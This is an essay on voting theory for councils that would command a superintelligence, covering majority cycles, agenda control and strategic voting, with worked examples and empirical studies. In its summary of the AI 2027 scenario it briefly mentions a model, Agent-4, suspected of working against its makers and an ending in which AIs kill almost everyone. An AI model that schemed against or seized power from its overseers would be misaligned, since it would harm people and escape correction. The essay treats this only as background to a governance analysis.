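# Majority cycles and strategic voting in councils that command a superintelligence

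## Councils, orders and voting rules

A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms the best humans in practically every field. No such system exists yet, and much of the worry about building one concerns whether it would obey anybody. Even if it obeyed a small group, such as a company's board or a committee of ministers, the group would still need a way to turn its members' differing wishes into one instruction. If one member wanted the system to work on medicine and another on defence, its obedience would not determine which it should do.

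A council that commands a superintelligence needs a procedure for turning its members' wishes into one instruction. Social choice theory studies such procedures, and many of its results are about their flaws. Majority decisions can contradict one another, so whoever sets the order of votes can sometimes choose the outcome. Members can also get results they prefer by voting against their real wishes.

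Here, a council is a group of three to about fifteen members whose joint decisions the AI obeys. An order is an instruction that the AI carries out because the council has adopted it. Human committees have lived with flawed voting procedures for centuries, but the flaws matter more when a very fast, faithfully obedient AI carries out the orders, partly because most of the usual chances to stop or correct a bad decision disappear. Human officials who receive a muddled or outrageous order ask for clarification, stall, leak it or resign, and many decisions take them months to carry out, during which the committee can reconsider.

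### The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*

The best-known picture of such a council is in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that Vice President JD Vance has read, according to Axios (*First look*, 2026). It narrates month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds superhuman AI. In October 2027 of the story, a newspaper publishes a leaked memo warning that the company's newest model, Agent-4, may be working against its makers. The government responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials, which has to decide whether to keep using the model.

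The story splits into two endings at this vote. In one, the Committee votes 6–4 to continue, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down, and humans keep control. Two members vote differently in the two endings. If only one had, the result would have been a 5–5 tie, for which the story has no rule.

In the slowdown ending the Committee grows to between ten and twenty people: five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. Its written rules rank orders it has formally approved above those of individual project leaders. They also require sign-off from the full Committee for changes to the Spec, the written document of goals and principles that is supposed to guide the AI. Read strictly, this makes every person on the Committee a veto member, someone without whose consent nothing passes, but it could mean only that the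 Committee must approve as a body. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not settle which. All members, with their staff and AI assistants, can read the logs of every interaction with the AI, so that nobody can secretly enlist it against the others.

Members disagree in this ending, and each disagreement ends differently. In February 2028 the AI sets out three strategies towards China, which are to do nothing, race for superiority, or make a deal. The President chooses the race after consulting his advisors and the Committee, without a vote. In March the members back different candidates in the coming election and argue over who may use the AI for political advice. Some want the sitting government to use it to learn which policies people like, while others reply that rival candidates are equally entitled to it. The Committee settles on equal access for both major parties, partly from idealism and partly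 because of an unspoken threat that somebody would blow the whistle. By September the Committee includes the President and several of his allies but few supporters of the candidate opposing his party, yet enough members vote to keep the election fair.

The members once ask, with the AI's help, whether a rewritten Spec could balance everyone's interests, perhaps as a weighted compromise that gives each Committee member equal weight, but they mostly avoid answering. In an appendix on who rules in the long run, Kokotajlo and colleagues add that if the Committee splits, neither side gets the AIs to itself, which would give Congress real influence. Members set on keeping power might also purge the objectors, overrule them or grant them some smaller concession. The story has no rule for choosing among three or more options or for resolving deadlock. That hardly matters in a scenario, but a real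 council would need both rules.

Kokotajlo and colleagues state that all this is a forecast, not advice. Their group, the AI Futures Project, does make recommendations in the sequel, *AI 2040*, where Axios reports that the group wants power spread across more companies and countries. Other writers propose decision-making bodies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) includes a board that would approve limits on the authority of AI systems used to speed up research, and another proposal would create an international board to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI).

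No council has yet commanded a superintelligence, so every claim about how one would do so is an inference. Some of these inferences rest on theorems, which hold for any council that meets their assumptions, whatever it commands. But a proof that some member could gain by voting insincerely doesn't show whether that member would notice the opportunity or risk taking it. Experiments with human committees and the records of real ones provide evidence about this, though their members were directing budgets and staff rather than a superintelligence. Tests of present AI systems give a little evidence about how a machine counts votes, judges what people want or advises a voter, but a far more capable system may behave differently.

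### Options, rankings and rules

The example council has three members, Ana, Ben and Chen. They must decide what their AI will do next year with the capacity left over after its standing duties. An option is a possible order put to the council on a question. Here the options are medicine, defence and space, and some examples add a fourth, leaving the capacity idle.

A ranking is one member's list of the options from best to worst, and a profile is the list of all the members' rankings. One possible profile looks like this:

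| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | medicine | space | defence |
| Ben | defence | space | medicine |
| Chen | space | medicine | defence |

An order rule is the fixed procedure that turns the members' reports into an order. The council must adopt it before anyone knows which profile of rankings will come up, so the rule must yield an answer for every possible profile. Three options allow six rankings without ties, so three members can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. Adding the idle option raises the number of rankings to 24 and the number of profiles to 13,824.

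Suppose each council member names one option, an option with two votes wins, and Ana's choice wins if all three members name different options. A sincere vote states the member's true ranking or, if the ballot has room for only one name, their true first choice. If all three vote sincerely under the profile above, they name medicine, defence and space, so Ana's choice wins and the AI works on medicine. That is the worst result for Ben. He can avoid it by naming space, his second choice, which then wins with two votes. His vote is a misreport, meaning that it states a false ranking in order to get a better result.

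A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Space is the Condorcet winner here. Ben and Chen prefer it to medicine, and Ana and Chen prefer it to defence, so it wins both contests 2–1. Ben's misreport moved the council from medicine to the Condorcet winner, which is a reason not to treat every misreport as harmful.

A Condorcet winner need not be anybody's favourite. Suppose Ana ranks medicine first, Ben ranks defence first and Chen ranks space first, and all three rank idle second. Idle then beats each of the other options 2–1, although no member would choose it if deciding alone. Some profiles have no Condorcet winner because the majorities form a cycle.

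The choice of rule can decide the result even when everybody votes sincerely. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers who train AI systems on many people's judgments should borrow from social choice theory, and they give an example with 23 voters and three options, A, B and C:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
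|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three well-known voting rules, each with its defenders, pick different winners from these ballots. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C gets 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is C with six, and passes those ballots to their next choice. A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs uses the head-to-head majorities, which form a cycle here (A over B by 12–11, B over C by 13–10, C over A by 15–8). The rule discards the narrowest, A's win over B, so B wins.

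Members can submit rankings, but Conitzer and colleagues also list approval votes, numerical ratings, and free-form comments that a language model converts into preferences. The last format gives the AI a part in deciding what the members have said, which a council should consider before adopting it for convenience.

### A single order, a ranking or a policy

A council may need a single order, such as to work on medicine next year. It may want a full ranking, so that the AI can move to the next option if the first becomes impossible. Or it may want a written policy, a set of principles that the AI applies to cases on which the council never voted. A voting rule that works well for one of these may work poorly for another. Social choice theorists distinguish between the first two. A social choice function picks a winner or a set of acceptable options, while a social welfare function, as the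 economist Kenneth Arrow used the term, returns a complete ranking.

The Borda count ranks the options on the 23 ballots C, B, A. If the AI begins on C and finds it impossible, the ranking sends it to B. Yet 12 of the 23 voters prefer A to B, so a second vote on the remaining options would choose A. A council that adopts a ranking to avoid a second meeting may therefore get an order that the second meeting would have rejected. Whether that is a fault depends on what the members meant the ranking to do, which they should settle when they adopt it.

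With a policy, the disagreement moves into the drafting. Conitzer and colleagues discuss constitutional AI, in which people write down principles and the developer trains the model to conform to them. They point out that somebody must still decide who contributes principles and how to combine the contributions. The method's inventors drew up their own list more or less ad hoc, for research purposes. Voting on a policy is also difficult because a document of ten clauses, each of which the council may accept or reject, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions, more than any member will rank. In practice, councils will vote clause by clause or on a draft that someone has prepared.

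A council that commands a superintelligence will probably rely on policies more than a human committee does, because the AIs work so fast. In the slowdown ending, almost a million AI researchers are working at 40 times human speed by April 2028. No committee could vote on more than a small fraction of what they do, so the Spec has to cover the rest.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, model a deployed AI system as a social choice function, with people's preferences as the input and the system's behaviour as the output. They want everyone whom AI affects to control it, and they object that a small number of decision-makers now make the consequential design choices. Their model applies just as well to a council. The written rule is then only one part of the real order rule, which also includes how the AI interprets a vague order or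 a clause that does not quite fit the case.

### Why small numbers matter

In a large electorate, one ballot almost never changes the result, so most voters have little to gain from voting strategically. One vote is much more likely to decide the result in a council. Suppose a council votes by majority on two options, and every other member's vote is a coin toss. In a council of three, the other two split evenly half the time, and the third vote then decides. The chance that a given vote decides is 3 in 8 with five members and about 21 per cent with fifteen. In an electorate of a million and one, it is roughly 1 in 1,250. Real votes are not coin tosses, and a member of a firm minority bloc may never cast a deciding vote, but the gap between a council and an electorate is very large on any reasonable assumption.

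Small councils also produce ties. If each of three members is equally likely to favour any of three options, all three favourites differ in two cases out of nine, and the tie-breaking clause alone then determines the outcome. In the example above, that clause settled the result in Ana's favour. People who draft voting rules tend to leave the clause until last, but in a small council it deserves nearly as much attention as the main rule.

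Members of a council also know one another, which helps them predict each other's votes. Ben's misreport works only because he expects Ana to name medicine and Chen to name space; had he been wrong about Chen, he would have given up his first choice for nothing. He would need polling to predict votes in a national election, but a few months of meetings are enough in a council of three. He could also ask the AI, which would presumably predict his colleagues' votes better than he could. The open logs in *AI 2027* would expose him if he did, but they would also show every member what the others have been asking the AI about, which is a fair guide to how they will vote.

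## Finding out whether majority votes can run in a circle

In the first profile of Ana, Ben and Chen, space beat both of its rivals head to head. If Ana swaps her second and third choices and the other two change nothing, space loses that position and no other option takes it:

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | medicine | defence | space |
| Ben | defence | space | medicine |
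| Chen | space | medicine | defence |

Ana and Chen prefer medicine to defence, Ana and Ben prefer defence to space, and Ben and Chen prefer space to medicine. Each option therefore loses 2–1 to one of the others, so whatever the council picks, two of its three members would rather have something else. This is a majority cycle, also called Condorcet's paradox after the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political philosopher who described it in 1785. Each member's own ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when their votes are combined.

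### An AI that follows the latest majority

Suppose any member may call a vote between the current order and one alternative, and the AI carries out the most recent winner. It starts on medicine. Ben and Chen vote to move it to space, Ana and Ben then move it to defence, and Ana and Chen move it back to medicine. After three votes the council is back where it began, each member has been on the winning side twice, and the rule allows a fourth vote. If every switch wastes 5 per cent of the year's capacity in abandoned work, each full cycle wastes 15 per cent, and the council will have used up the whole year's capacity before the seventh cycle ends.

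Human organisations seldom cycle like this, partly because reversing a large project is slow and expensive. A member who only slightly prefers space to medicine will not vote to lose a twentieth of the year by switching, so a large loss from switching can break a cycle. A superintelligence would presumably lose less by changing course than a ministry does, which would give the members less reason to stop. Some instructions also cannot be reversed, such as one to publish a technical secret. A cycle ends when the council gives such an instruction, and the option it is left with depends on timing or on whoever chose the sequence of votes.

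In the chapter on group decisions in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a software agent chooses a holiday for three people whose rankings form the same cycle. The rankings are symmetrical, so they give the agent no reason to favour any destination. The textbook suggests that the agent may do better to explain that the three people's preferences cannot be reconciled than to return a group preference with bad properties. A council's rule for giving orders could likewise require the AI to compare the members' rankings before it acts, report any cycle, and keep to the current order until the members settle the matter. This would stop the AI from going round the cycle, but it would also favour whoever likes the current order.

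### The chance of a cycle

With three members and three options, the chance of a majority cycle is about 5.6 per cent if all profiles are equally likely. A cycle of medicine over defence, defence over space and space over medicine needs at least two votes for each of its three comparisons, so at least six in all. A member with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the comparisons, because agreeing with all three would make the ranking circular. Three members can therefore supply at most six votes, so each must agree with exactly two comparisons and each must reject a different one. Only the three rankings in the table above do this, one per member, and they can be assigned in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. A cycle in the opposite direction gives another six, making 12 of the 216 possible profiles. At that rate, a council that voted on fifty such questions a year would have about three cycles.

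The calculation also gives a quick check for a council of three. If any two members have the same favourite, that favourite is the Condorcet winner and no search is needed. A cycle is possible only when all three favourites differ, and a quarter of those profiles contain one.

Adding members raises the chance only a little. By the same count, 540 of the 7,776 possible profiles for five members are cyclic, or 6.9 per cent, and the figure levels off at about 8.8 per cent for very large groups. Adding options raises the chance much more. If Ana, Ben and Chen also consider leaving the capacity idle, the chance that no option beats all the others doubles to 11.1 per cent. In simulations with 25 voters and random rankings, that chance was 8.4 per cent with three options, 24.2 per cent with five and 47.5 per cent with ten.

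*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), a paper on training language models on several people's rankings of possible responses, proves that when three or more people rank options at random, the chance of a majority cycle somewhere in the list approaches certainty as the list grows. The proof divides the list into small separate groups, each with a fixed chance of cycling. For a council of three, each separate group of three options has a 1 in 18 chance of cycling, so a list of thirty contains a cycle at least 43 per cent of the time, and a list of ninety at least 82 per cent. Many of those cycles would be harmless, since they would involve only options that nobody was going to choose. But a superintelligence could presumably draft ninety workable options as easily as three, and a council that asked for all of them would raise its risk of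 a cycle.

All these figures assume that every ranking is equally likely and that members form theirs independently. Real members read the same briefings, often owe their seats to the same people, and argue with one another before they vote. Their rankings tend to follow one or two underlying disagreements, which makes cycles rarer. But cycles can also occur more than 5.6 per cent of the time. *Condorcet Winner Probabilities* shows that a Condorcet winner is least likely when each voter draws at random from the rotations of a single ranking, such as the three rankings in the table above. With three such voters, majority votes would cycle in 6 cases out of 27, or 22 per cent. Fixed roles could make cycles even more common. If Ana, Ben and Chen represented three departments whose interests produced these three rankings, their majority votes might cycle on every question that affected those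 interests.

### How many options a rule can handle

A council can rule out cycles in advance by limiting the number of options or by requiring more votes for a change. The game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura proved in 1979 exactly when this works. Under a given voting rule, a group of members is winning if it can replace one order with another. The rule's Nakamura number is the size of the smallest collection of winning groups that have no member common to all of them. If there are fewer options than this number, at least one option is always unbeaten, whatever the members' rankings. Otherwise, some combination of rankings produces a cycle that leaves no option unbeaten.

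With majority voting among three members, the winning groups of two are Ana and Ben, Ben and Chen, and Ana and Chen. Any two of these pairs share a member, but nobody belongs to all three, so the Nakamura number is 3. The rule is therefore guaranteed to avoid cycles only when there are two options.

If a decision needs four votes out of five, a winning group can leave out at most one member. It takes five such groups for every member to be left out of at least one, so the number is 5 and the rule cannot produce a cycle among four options. A cycle becomes possible with five options: if the five members hold the five rotations of the ranking A, B, C, D, E, then A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, D beats E and E beats A, each by 4 votes to 1.

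Under a rule of seven out of nine, a winning group can leave out two members. Four winning groups can together leave out at most eight of the nine, so it again takes five for every member to be left out of at least one, and the rule can again allow four options without a cycle. In general, the Nakamura number is the size of the council divided by the number of members a winning group can leave out, rounded up.

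| Votes needed | Members a winning group can leave out | Nakamura number | Options the rule can always handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 of 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 of 9 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 12 of 15 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 14 of 15 | 1 | 15 | 14 |
| Any rule with a veto member | never the veto member | infinite | any number |

A veto member belongs to every winning group, so no collection of winning groups can lack a common member. A more direct reason such a council never cycles is that every change needs the veto member's consent. Each change therefore moves the council to an option that this member ranks higher than the last, so the council can never return to an option it has left.

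The more options a council votes on, the larger the majority it needs to rule out cycles. With ten options, a rule must require more than nine tenths of the votes, which in a council of ten or fewer means everybody. High thresholds also make deadlock more likely. If a council of five requires four votes, any two members can block a change, and several options may be unbeaten at once. The rule then gives no way to choose between them, except by keeping the one the AI is already carrying out. If the rules of the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* do give every member a veto, the committee could not cycle over the Spec, but any member could keep a bad clause in force. High thresholds suit orders that the council cannot undo, because doing nothing is usually the safer default. They are much less suitable for a standing order that members come to suspect is harmful and need to stop quickly.

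### Options on a single line

The Scottish economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority votes over more than two options cannot run in a circle if the members' preferences are single-peaked. That means the options lie on a line, and each member has one best point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. With an odd number of members, the middle member's best point is then the Condorcet winner.

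Suppose the council is deciding what share of the AI's capacity should go to defence. Ana wants 10 per cent, Chen 30 and Ben 60. Ana and Chen both vote for 30 per cent over any higher share, and Chen and Ben both vote for it over any lower one. So 30 per cent wins every contest, even if the council can choose any share from 0 to 100. Majority votes among the other shares don't produce a cycle either. If the preferences really are single-peaked, rules that pick the middle member's preferred share also give nobody a reason to misreport.

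With three options, the rankings are single-peaked if and only if there is an option that nobody ranks last, which can then go in the middle of the line. In the cyclic profile, Ana ranks space last, Ben ranks medicine last and Chen ranks defence last, so no arrangement works. Before Ana swapped her lower choices, nobody ranked space last, so it could go in the middle.

Questions of amount are the most likely to pass. How much capacity to give one purpose, how long to wait before training a successor, how large a risk to accept and how many of the AI's actions need human approval all have a natural order from less to more. Different kinds of work, such as medicine, defence and space, have no such order. Even a question of amount can fail if a member thinks a half measure is worthless. For example, Ana might rank the options for a missile shield as none, half, full, and Chen might rank them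 as half, full, none. If Ben thinks only a full shield is any use and would otherwise save the money, he ranks them as full, none, half. Majorities then prefer none to half, half to full, and full to none.

The three strategies towards China in *AI 2027* raise the same difficulty. They could be ordered by how confrontational they are, from making a deal, to doing nothing, to racing for superiority. A member who ranks doing nothing last does not fit that order. If the deal is placed in the middle instead, a member who ranks racing first, doing nothing second and a deal last does not fit.

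When a choice involves two scales at once, such as how much to spend on defence and how freely the AI may act, a Condorcet winner exists only if the voters' best points balance one another around a centre. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) reviews this theory and describes such a balance as highly unlikely in a large national election. If three members each judge proposals by distance from their own best point, the three points must lie on one straight line for there to be a Condorcet winner. Otherwise, cycles can extend over the whole set of options, and whoever sets the order of votes gains a great deal of power.

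The possible divisions of a fixed stock among the members can never be put on a line if each member wants as much as possible. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen share 90 units of the AI's time for their own projects. An equal split of 30 each loses to 45 for Ana, 45 for Ben and nothing for Chen. Every other split can also be beaten, because some member always has a positive share and the other two can vote to divide it between them. For example, 60–30–0 (in the order Ana, Ben, Chen) loses to 0–60–30, which loses to 30–0–60, which loses to 60–30–0.

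The same problem arises under any threshold short of unanimity. In a council of fifteen where fourteen votes are necessary, fourteen members can always agree to share out what the fifteenth holds. Giving Ana a veto does produce an unbeaten split, but only the one in which she gets everything. A council whose AI creates great wealth will eventually have to decide how to divide it. A vote between medicine, defence and space also becomes a vote on dividing wealth when each member has a stake in one of them.

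Barbaro and Kurella note that some scholars regard cycles as a protection for minorities. When every majority is unstable, members who lose today may win next time, so nobody has to accept permanent defeat. This argument has some merit for a council dividing its AI's working hours week by week, but much less once a majority can use the AI to remove the losers or to give away something that cannot be recovered.

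### Cycles in real votes

Political scientists have argued for decades over how often majority votes in real groups form cycles. William Riker argued in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982) that nobody can safely read the result of a vote as the will of the people, because it may be the product of a hidden cycle or manipulation. He also thought that losing politicians had a strong reason to introduce new issues that would split the winning side. One of his examples was the 1846 votes in the U.S. House of Representatives on the Wilmot Proviso, an amendment to ban slavery in land acquired from Mexico. In his reconstruction, the majorities were cyclic.

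The weakness of Riker's reconstruction is that Congress recorded votes, not complete rankings, so he had to infer what each group of members thought about the contests that never took place. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), the political theorist Gerry Mackie went through the published examples one at a time and argued that a more plausible reading of the record usually removes the cycle. Most later work has looked for data that depend less on the historian's judgment.

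Van Deemen's 2014 review gathered studies of 265 elections, large and small, and found 25 cycles, or 9.4 per cent. That figure is probably too high, because researchers are more likely to write about elections that cycled. Van Deemen concluded that it was still unsettled how much cycles matter in practice. Several studies with clearer samples suggest a lower figure. *Approval Voting, Borda Winners, and Condorcet Winners* (Michel Regenwetter and Bernard Grofman, 1998) examined ten elections in which voters approved as many candidates as they liked. Seven were suitable for a statistical method that infers rankings from such ballots, and six of those seven had no majority cycle. *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule* (Regenwetter and colleagues, 2002) argued from survey-based preferences rather than theoretical ones, and treated the risk that a sample's majority differs from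 its population's as a separate problem.

Barbaro and Kurella have the widest coverage. They used surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which about 1,730 people per election rated the parties or candidates on an eleven-point scale, and converted the ratings into rankings. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle. One of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011, but the cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. They also redrew each sample 10,000 times to check whether they might have missed cycles by chance, and in 198 of the parliamentary elections no redrawn sample contained a cycle.

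Cycles in large electorates do exist. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found one in a poll that asked Danish voters to compare possible prime ministers in pairs. Ballots on which voters wrote their rankings supply more, though few. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, a paper that proposes a new voting rule, tested the rule on four collections of them:

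| Votes | Number | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked elections in the United States | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Australian state and local elections | 328 | 100% |
| Polls on a free online voting service | 22,309 | 73.6% |

The online polls look quite different from the public elections, and they are the closest in the table to a council. Those with a Condorcet winner had 33 ballots and nine options on average, compared with an average of 70,794 voters and five candidates in the American elections. Some of the 26 per cent without a Condorcet winner had ties rather than cycles, and ties are common when few people vote. Andrew Myers, who runs the service, separated ties from cycles in an earlier set of 10,354 non-political polls. He found cycles in 17 per cent of those with at least ten votes, 2.1 per cent of those with at least a hundred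 and 1.2 per cent of those with at least three hundred.

If rankings were random, the opposite would hold, and a larger group would be slightly more likely to cycle. When real opinions have some common structure, it shows more reliably in a large electorate, while in a small group a single odd ranking can disrupt it. The national elections are therefore weak evidence about a council of seven, however many countries they come from. They also concern parties, which voters can usually place from left to right, and how often one option beats every other depends on the subject. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) counts sports results and other rankings as elections. An option beat every other in 86 per cent of all its cases, but in only 37 per cent of the rankings of cities. In another 28 per cent of the city rankings some option was unbeaten, and in the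 remaining third or so every option lost to at least one other.

No one has measured how often majority votes run in a circle in councils of three to fifteen people deciding what a powerful AI should do. Myers's figure of 17 per cent seems a better starting point than the near-zero rate for national elections, though his polls involved larger groups and presumably much lower stakes. The rate should be lower when a council is deciding on an amount and much higher when it is dividing spoils.

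Real cycles also tend to be narrow. In the Minneapolis council election of 2021, one of the two American cases in Todd and Volić's collection, the three leading candidates beat one another by 225, 73 and 15 votes, with roughly 10,000 people voting. In a council of three, every cycle is as narrow as it can be, and any member can end it by moving their second choice to the top. Defence wins if Ana does this, space wins if Ben does, and medicine wins if Chen does. Each member can therefore secure their second choice by conceding, but has a reason to wait, because a concession by one of the other two would give them their first choice. Ana hopes that Chen will concede, but if Ben concedes before him, she gets space, which she ranks last.

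## Deciding who sets the order of votes

Ana, Ben and Chen can end their cycle if one of them concedes, but many committees would hold a knockout instead of waiting for a concession. In a knockout, members vote between two options, drop the loser and put the winner against the next option until only one is left. This always ends, but when there is a cycle, the result depends on the agenda, which is the list of options and the order in which members vote on them, so whoever writes the agenda can choose what the AI will do.

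### Sincere votes and backward reasoning

Ana still ranks medicine first, defence second and space last. Ben ranks defence first, then space, then medicine, and Chen ranks space first, then medicine, then defence. Suppose the council votes on medicine against defence and then puts the winner against space. If everybody votes sincerely, medicine wins the first vote 2–1 and loses the second 2–1, so the AI works on space. With sincere voting, the option that enters last wins in all three possible sequences, because it always faces the one option it can beat. The last column below shows what happens if the members look ahead.

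| First vote | Enters last | Result if all vote sincerely | Result if all look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| medicine against defence | space | space | defence |
| defence against space | medicine | medicine | space |
| space against medicine | defence | defence | medicine |

In the first sequence, sincere voting gives Ana her last choice. She does better by voting for defence in the first vote, although she prefers medicine. Defence then wins with her vote and Ben's and goes on to beat space, so she gets her second choice. Medicine would have lost the second vote anyway, so the first vote was in effect a choice between space and defence.

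Robin Farquharson described this kind of reasoning in *Theory of Voting* (1969) and called it sophisticated voting. A member starts from the final vote, where everybody votes sincerely because there are no later votes to anticipate. She works out which option would win each possible final vote, treats the first vote as a choice between those winners, and votes for the one she prefers. With a longer agenda, she works backward one vote at a time. To do this, she must know how the others rank the options and expect them to reason as she does.

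If the members look ahead, the agenda-writer needs a different sequence, but in this cycle she can still choose the result. She should put her favourite in the first vote, against the option that beats it. Ana would therefore want to know whether her colleagues vote sincerely or look ahead. If she wrongly guesses that they are sincere and brings medicine in last, she gets space. If she puts space against medicine first, she gets medicine or defence, however the others vote in that first round.

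If there is a Condorcet winner, it wins in any order of votes, whether members vote sincerely or strategically. The writer's control over the order therefore matters only when the majorities form a cycle, which the previous section suggests is uncommon but far from negligible in small groups. The writer can also leave the Condorcet winner off the list, and the other members cannot restore it by voting strategically.

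### How far a chain of votes can lead

An agenda can lead to more outcomes when the options differ in several respects at once, such as spending and risk. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) assumes that members judge each proposal by its distance from their own best point. It shows that if every proposal loses to some other proposal in a majority vote, a chain of such votes leads from any proposal to any other. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extends the result to almost any continuous preferences, provided that no two members' preferences coincide locally. A chain can end at a proposal that every member likes less than the one it started from.

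Dividing the AI's capacity shows how such a chain works. The council starts with equal shares, each member wants as much as possible, and Ana writes the agenda:

| Vote | New shares (Ana, Ben, Chen) | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | | |
| 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | Ana, Ben | Chen |
| 2 | 0, 3/4, 1/4 | Ben, Chen | Ana |
| 3 | 0.70, 0, 0.30 | Ana, Chen | Ben |
| 4 | 0.99, 0.01, 0 | Ana, Ben | Chen |

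Every vote passes 2–1, and Ana ends with 99 per cent, although she loses a vote along the way and briefly holds nothing. Ben and Chen would both rather have kept the equal shares, but the agenda never includes a vote between that first division and the last.

Members who looked ahead would stop this. Suppose they know all four proposals and know that the fourth vote is the last. At the third vote, Chen can see that he would lose his 30 per cent in the fourth, so he votes to keep the 25 per cent he has. The third proposal fails, and so does the fourth, which leaves Ana with nothing if the council reaches the second division. She therefore votes against her own first proposal. Chen also votes against it because he prefers a third to a quarter, and the council keeps its equal shares.

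### A proposer who waits for each vote

The equal shares survived partly because Ana had to announce her sequence in advance. Suppose instead that she alone makes proposals, there are two votes, and she chooses the second proposal after seeing the result of the first. Each member holds 30 units of capacity. She proposes 59 for herself, none for Ben and 31 for Chen.

Ben should vote for this. If it fails, Ana will propose it again in the final vote, where Chen will support it and Ben will get nothing. If it passes, she will use the final vote to propose 89 of the 90 units for herself and 1 for Ben, which is enough to win his support. Her plan relies on Ben expecting to be the one she drops. If neither colleague could guess which of them she would drop, both would refuse, and she would have to offer more.

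Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, proved a general version for a proposer who has no vote. She gets her favourite result, whatever the starting point and however well the voters reason, if she has enough rounds and if, for every option except her favourite, there is another that she and a majority both prefer. Dividing a fixed stock always meets the second condition unless some member has a veto, and three rounds are then enough under simple majority. For other thresholds, the number of rounds that suffices matches the Nakamura number from the previous section. She can therefore still get her favourite result in five rounds when four votes out of five are required, and in fifteen rounds when fourteen out of fifteen are required.

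Their opening example fits the cyclic council exactly if one adds a fourth option, medicine with a tenth of the capacity set aside for the council secretary's own project. Every member ranks this diluted medicine directly below medicine. The secretary, who has no vote, likes it best, followed by defence, space and plain medicine. The AI is already working on medicine, and the secretary has three rounds. She proposes space, then defence, then diluted medicine, and each passes 2–1. The council ends up with an option that all three members consider worse than the one it started with.

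Sincere members would fall for this, but members who look ahead do no better. If they reject space in the first round, the secretary has two rounds left and can move them from medicine to space and then to defence. If they accept it, she can move them to defence and then to diluted medicine. The first vote is therefore a choice between defence and diluted medicine, and Ana and Chen both prefer diluted medicine. Ana votes for space, the option she likes least, because she correctly expects it to lead to diluted medicine.

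A binding order of votes would have protected the council. If members anticipate later votes, an agenda fixed in advance cannot end at an option that the starting point covers. Option A covers option B if a majority prefers A to B and every option that beats A also beats B. Medicine, the starting point, covers diluted medicine, the secretary's first choice, so the best she could get from a fixed agenda is defence, her second choice.

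The proposer has less power when the options lie on a single line. In the previous section's example of defence's share of capacity, no proposal can move the council away from Chen's preferred 30 per cent. But the proposer can exploit a starting point far from 30. If the present share is 5 per cent and the secretary wants 60, she can propose 54, which Chen likes slightly better than 5. Ali and colleagues show that her condition almost always holds when a package contains three or more independent questions. She therefore gains by adding questions to a package, even settled ones where she already has what she wants.

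The proposer also gains from a deadline, because in the last round she can make an offer that the members must take or leave. Ali and colleagues compare their result with models in which she can keep reopening the question without limit, where her power is considerably smaller. In laboratory committees, chairs who could decide when to stop got results they liked better, and the voting could run to more than three times as many rounds.

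### Experiments with committees

The best-known field test took place in a large flying club that was to meet once and choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote. Earlier discussions had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and members had strong and conflicting opinions about those. Michael Levine and Charles Plott, two members who recount the episode in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), had preferences of their own and could shape the agenda. They wrote a series of questions, each of which removed some of the remaining fleets, and the club ended up with a fleet they favoured.

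One meeting cannot show what the club would have chosen under another agenda, so Levine and Plott took the question into the laboratory. They paid participants according to the option their group chose, which let them set everybody's preferences, and then varied the agenda. In their model, which does not assume full foresight, some people vote for the set of options that contains their favourite, some avoid the set that contains their worst, and others compare the average value of the two sets. They concluded that, within a range of circumstances, controlling the agenda is enough to control the decision, though they did not know how wide that range was. An agenda-writer evidently needs only to predict members' voting habits, even if the members are not perfectly sincere or perfectly rational.

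Cohen, Levine and Plott found that the agenda was a predominant influence on the result even in a setting designed to encourage discussion. This matters for a council, whose members will talk a good deal.

Committees behave differently when nobody controls the agenda. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, Fiorina and Plott (1978) gave groups of five a grid of possible decisions and paid each member more the closer the group's choice came to that member's best point. Any member could propose a move, and three votes passed it. When there was a stable point that no majority wanted to leave, the groups' choices fell close to it, and this prediction was more accurate than competing ones from economics, sociology and game theory. When the experimenters moved the best points so that no stable point existed, the groups still finished in the same central region, although under McKelvey's theorem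 they could have ended almost anywhere.

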